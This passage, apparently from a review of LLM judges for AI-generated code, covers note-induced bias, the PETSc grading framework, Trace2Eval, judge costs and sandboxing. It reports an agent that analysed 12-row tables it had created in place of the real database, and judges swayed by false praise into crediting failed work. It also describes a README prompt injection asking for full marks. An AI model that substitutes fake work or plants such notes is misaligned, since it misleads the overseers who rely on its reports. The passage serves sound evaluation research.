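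A note praising the work could lead the judge to give unfounded credit. One agent was asked to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but instead analysed tables it had created itself, with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, found the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying that the work was complete, the judge saw the real tables in a list but never queried them, and rated the work 95% complete. A repository judge could make the same mistake by giving credit for `data_loader.py` after seeing it in a directory listing, without opening it.

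Notes that claimed failure generally did more damage than notes that claimed success. The pattern reversed on SWE-bench Verified, the set of GitHub issues, where false praise led judges to accept 36% of the failed work they had previously rejected. Moving a note from the instructions to the middle of the agent's record roughly halved its effect. A README is more like a note in the record, so it may mislead a judge less than a line in the instructions.

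Brown and colleagues tested four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without a remedy, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts. Adding one sentence that told the judge not to rely on earlier reviews reduced this to 5%. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for every requirement reduced it only to 16%. Citations make invented files easier to catch, but they do little to stop a judge from interpreting the right evidence to fit the answer it was led to expect.

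The warning sentence also made the judge less likely to correct a wrong verdict when notes contradicted it; the share corrected fell from 30% to 12%. For a repository grader, it is simpler to leave earlier scores and reviewers' opinions out of the prompt. If a person suspects a fault, the prompt can ask the judge to test for it without saying it exists. In a related experiment, requests to check for a problem influenced Sonnet much less than claims that the problem existed.

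### Let programs decide what they can

Another way to limit such mistakes is to leave the judge fewer decisions. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, did this for programs that use PETSc, a library for large scientific calculations. Their system has 14 separate checks and runs the cheapest ones first:

1. **Four gates.** The program must compile, run without crashing, manage memory correctly and follow basic PETSc rules. If it fails any of these, it scores zero and grading stops.
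2. **Two measurements.** The system compares the program's numerical output with a known answer and times the run.
3. **Eight quality checks.** A language model handles six of them, such as readability and whether the chosen solver suits the problem. Fixed rules handle error handling and parallel programming.

The accuracy score is e^(−ε/τ), where ε is the relative error and τ is the tolerance, normally 0.001. An error of 0.1% therefore gives a score of 0.37 out of 1, and an error of 1% gives almost 0.

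Three models each made three attempts at six problems. Of the 54 programs, 25 scored zero because they failed to compile or run. All three of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at one problem crashed, even though the code was otherwise of high quality. Among programs that compiled and ran, each model's average for code quality was between 79 and 83 out of 100, but the averages for correctness ranged from 33 to 76. A judge that only read the code could easily have scored well-written but incorrect programs too high.

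Replacing the GPT-5.2 judge with Claude Opus 4.6 changed the scores of 12 programs by an average of only 1.1 points, partly because automated checks determine most of the score. The small change does not show that the judges are right about readability or solver choice, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared those scores with PETSc experts' opinions.

The method needs two changes before it can grade repositories without a reference. The first is to the accuracy score, which depends on a reference because the known answers came from handwritten PETSc programs. A program could instead test properties that the paper states, such as whether the loader returns images of a certain size with values between 0 and 1. This would catch an empty `load_images` without anyone writing a correct one.

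Giving code a zero for failing to run is also too harsh. Under a strict gate, 86 of the 90 repositories generated by Seo and colleagues would have scored the same as an empty one, in many cases because of a missing package or a broken import. It would be better to report separately whether the code ran and include the error message.

### Stating the evidence that each score needs

Some qualities are too broad for a program to check. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) use a judge for these and specify the evidence it must have. They rebuilt 129 tasks from real sessions with coding agents, and the judge grades each result from 0 to 2 on 11 qualities. Seven grades are based on the source code. The other four, including whether the code works and whether its interface is usable, also require evidence from running it.

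The judge must find where the code implements each requirement or record that it is absent. It must also distinguish working extra features from placeholders and decorative buttons. These rules target faults much like those in the invented repository. In one real task, an agent had built the server side of a workflow manager but left a placeholder where the interface should be. The project scored 0 for interaction, then 2 after the agent added pages and forms and a browser test confirmed that they worked.

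The judge also has to separate a fault in the submission from a failure to collect evidence. If a browser crashes on the grader's machine, the submission should not lose marks. The system runs the whole process three times, collecting fresh evidence each time, and averages the valid grades. If no run produces a valid grade for some quality, the system leaves that quality out and rescales the remaining weights. This is fair when the grader's equipment is at fault, but it could hide a serious problem if the judge wrongly blames the equipment. The final report should list any ungraded qualities.

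Even with clear evidence rules, the judge did not agree closely with people. Shi and colleagues compared its grades with human grades on 56 results. On the exact grade, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.173, compared with 0.542 for the human annotators. The judge and the final human reference agreed 93.0% of the time on whether a quality deserved more than 0, but this is an easy test because most grades were above 0.

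That comparison favours the humans, because the person who set the reference grades had seen the human annotators' grades. The judge still did much worse in a fairer comparison, where two independent annotators agreed with each other at 0.341 and the judge agreed with each of them at 0.144. Its average grade was only 0.02 points above the reference, so it was not lenient overall, but it gave slightly too much credit (0.16 points) for whether the code worked, even with evidence from running it.

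### Tools or a file list?

None of these studies graded the same repositories with a tool-using judge and with P2C-Ex. We can still compare what the two methods require.

The file count and directory tree in P2C-Ex cost almost nothing, because a short program produces them and they add little text to the prompt. A judge with tools usually has to process its growing record again before each new action. If it starts with N tokens and each action adds d, then T steps require it to read

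T × N + d × T(T − 1)/2

tokens in total. Suppose that the paper and instructions take 10,000 tokens and each action adds 1,000. Thirty steps then come to 735,000 tokens. A fixed prompt that also held a 70,000-token repository would have 80,000, or 640,000 for the eight repeats in the Paper2Code protocol. One investigation would thus involve about as much reading as all eight repeats, though many providers charge less for text that a model has already processed. For a small repository, the fixed prompt would be much cheaper.

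Running the code can cost more than running the judge. The PETSc problems finish in seconds on one computer, but a machine-learning repository may need a large dataset and hours on specialised chips. A short run on a few images would show whether the data loader and training code work, but not whether the method reaches the accuracy reported in the paper.

Listing a repository's files doesn't run any of its code, but running unknown code could delete files, steal passwords or send data elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore compile and run every program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can affect. A repository grader should also use a sandbox, with a disposable copy of the repository, no stored passwords, a time limit and, where possible, no internet access. Without internet access, the grader may have to download packages and data beforehand.

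You et al. also warn of prompt injection, in which the material being judged contains instructions to the model, such as a line in a README to award full marks. This can also affect a judge that uses a fixed prompt, but it is more dangerous when the judge can run commands. The judge should also not be able to change the submission, since it might write a small `train.py` for a test and later count that file as the author's work. *Trace2Eval* lets its agents set up the environment but not alter the source code.

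A judge with tools may open different files on each run and reach a different verdict, whereas a program will return the same file list every time. The judge therefore needs repeated runs, which multiply the cost, but it leaves a record that a person can check. If it reports that `load_images` returns nothing, anyone can run the same command, which is much easier than working out why a judge with a fixed prompt gave a 4.

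It makes sense to start with the checks that take little compute, as the PETSc system does. A program can establish the simple facts first, and a judge with a fixed prompt can then compare the code with the paper. Tools are most useful for the components that most affect the score, particularly when the judge would otherwise give credit for something it has not seen working.
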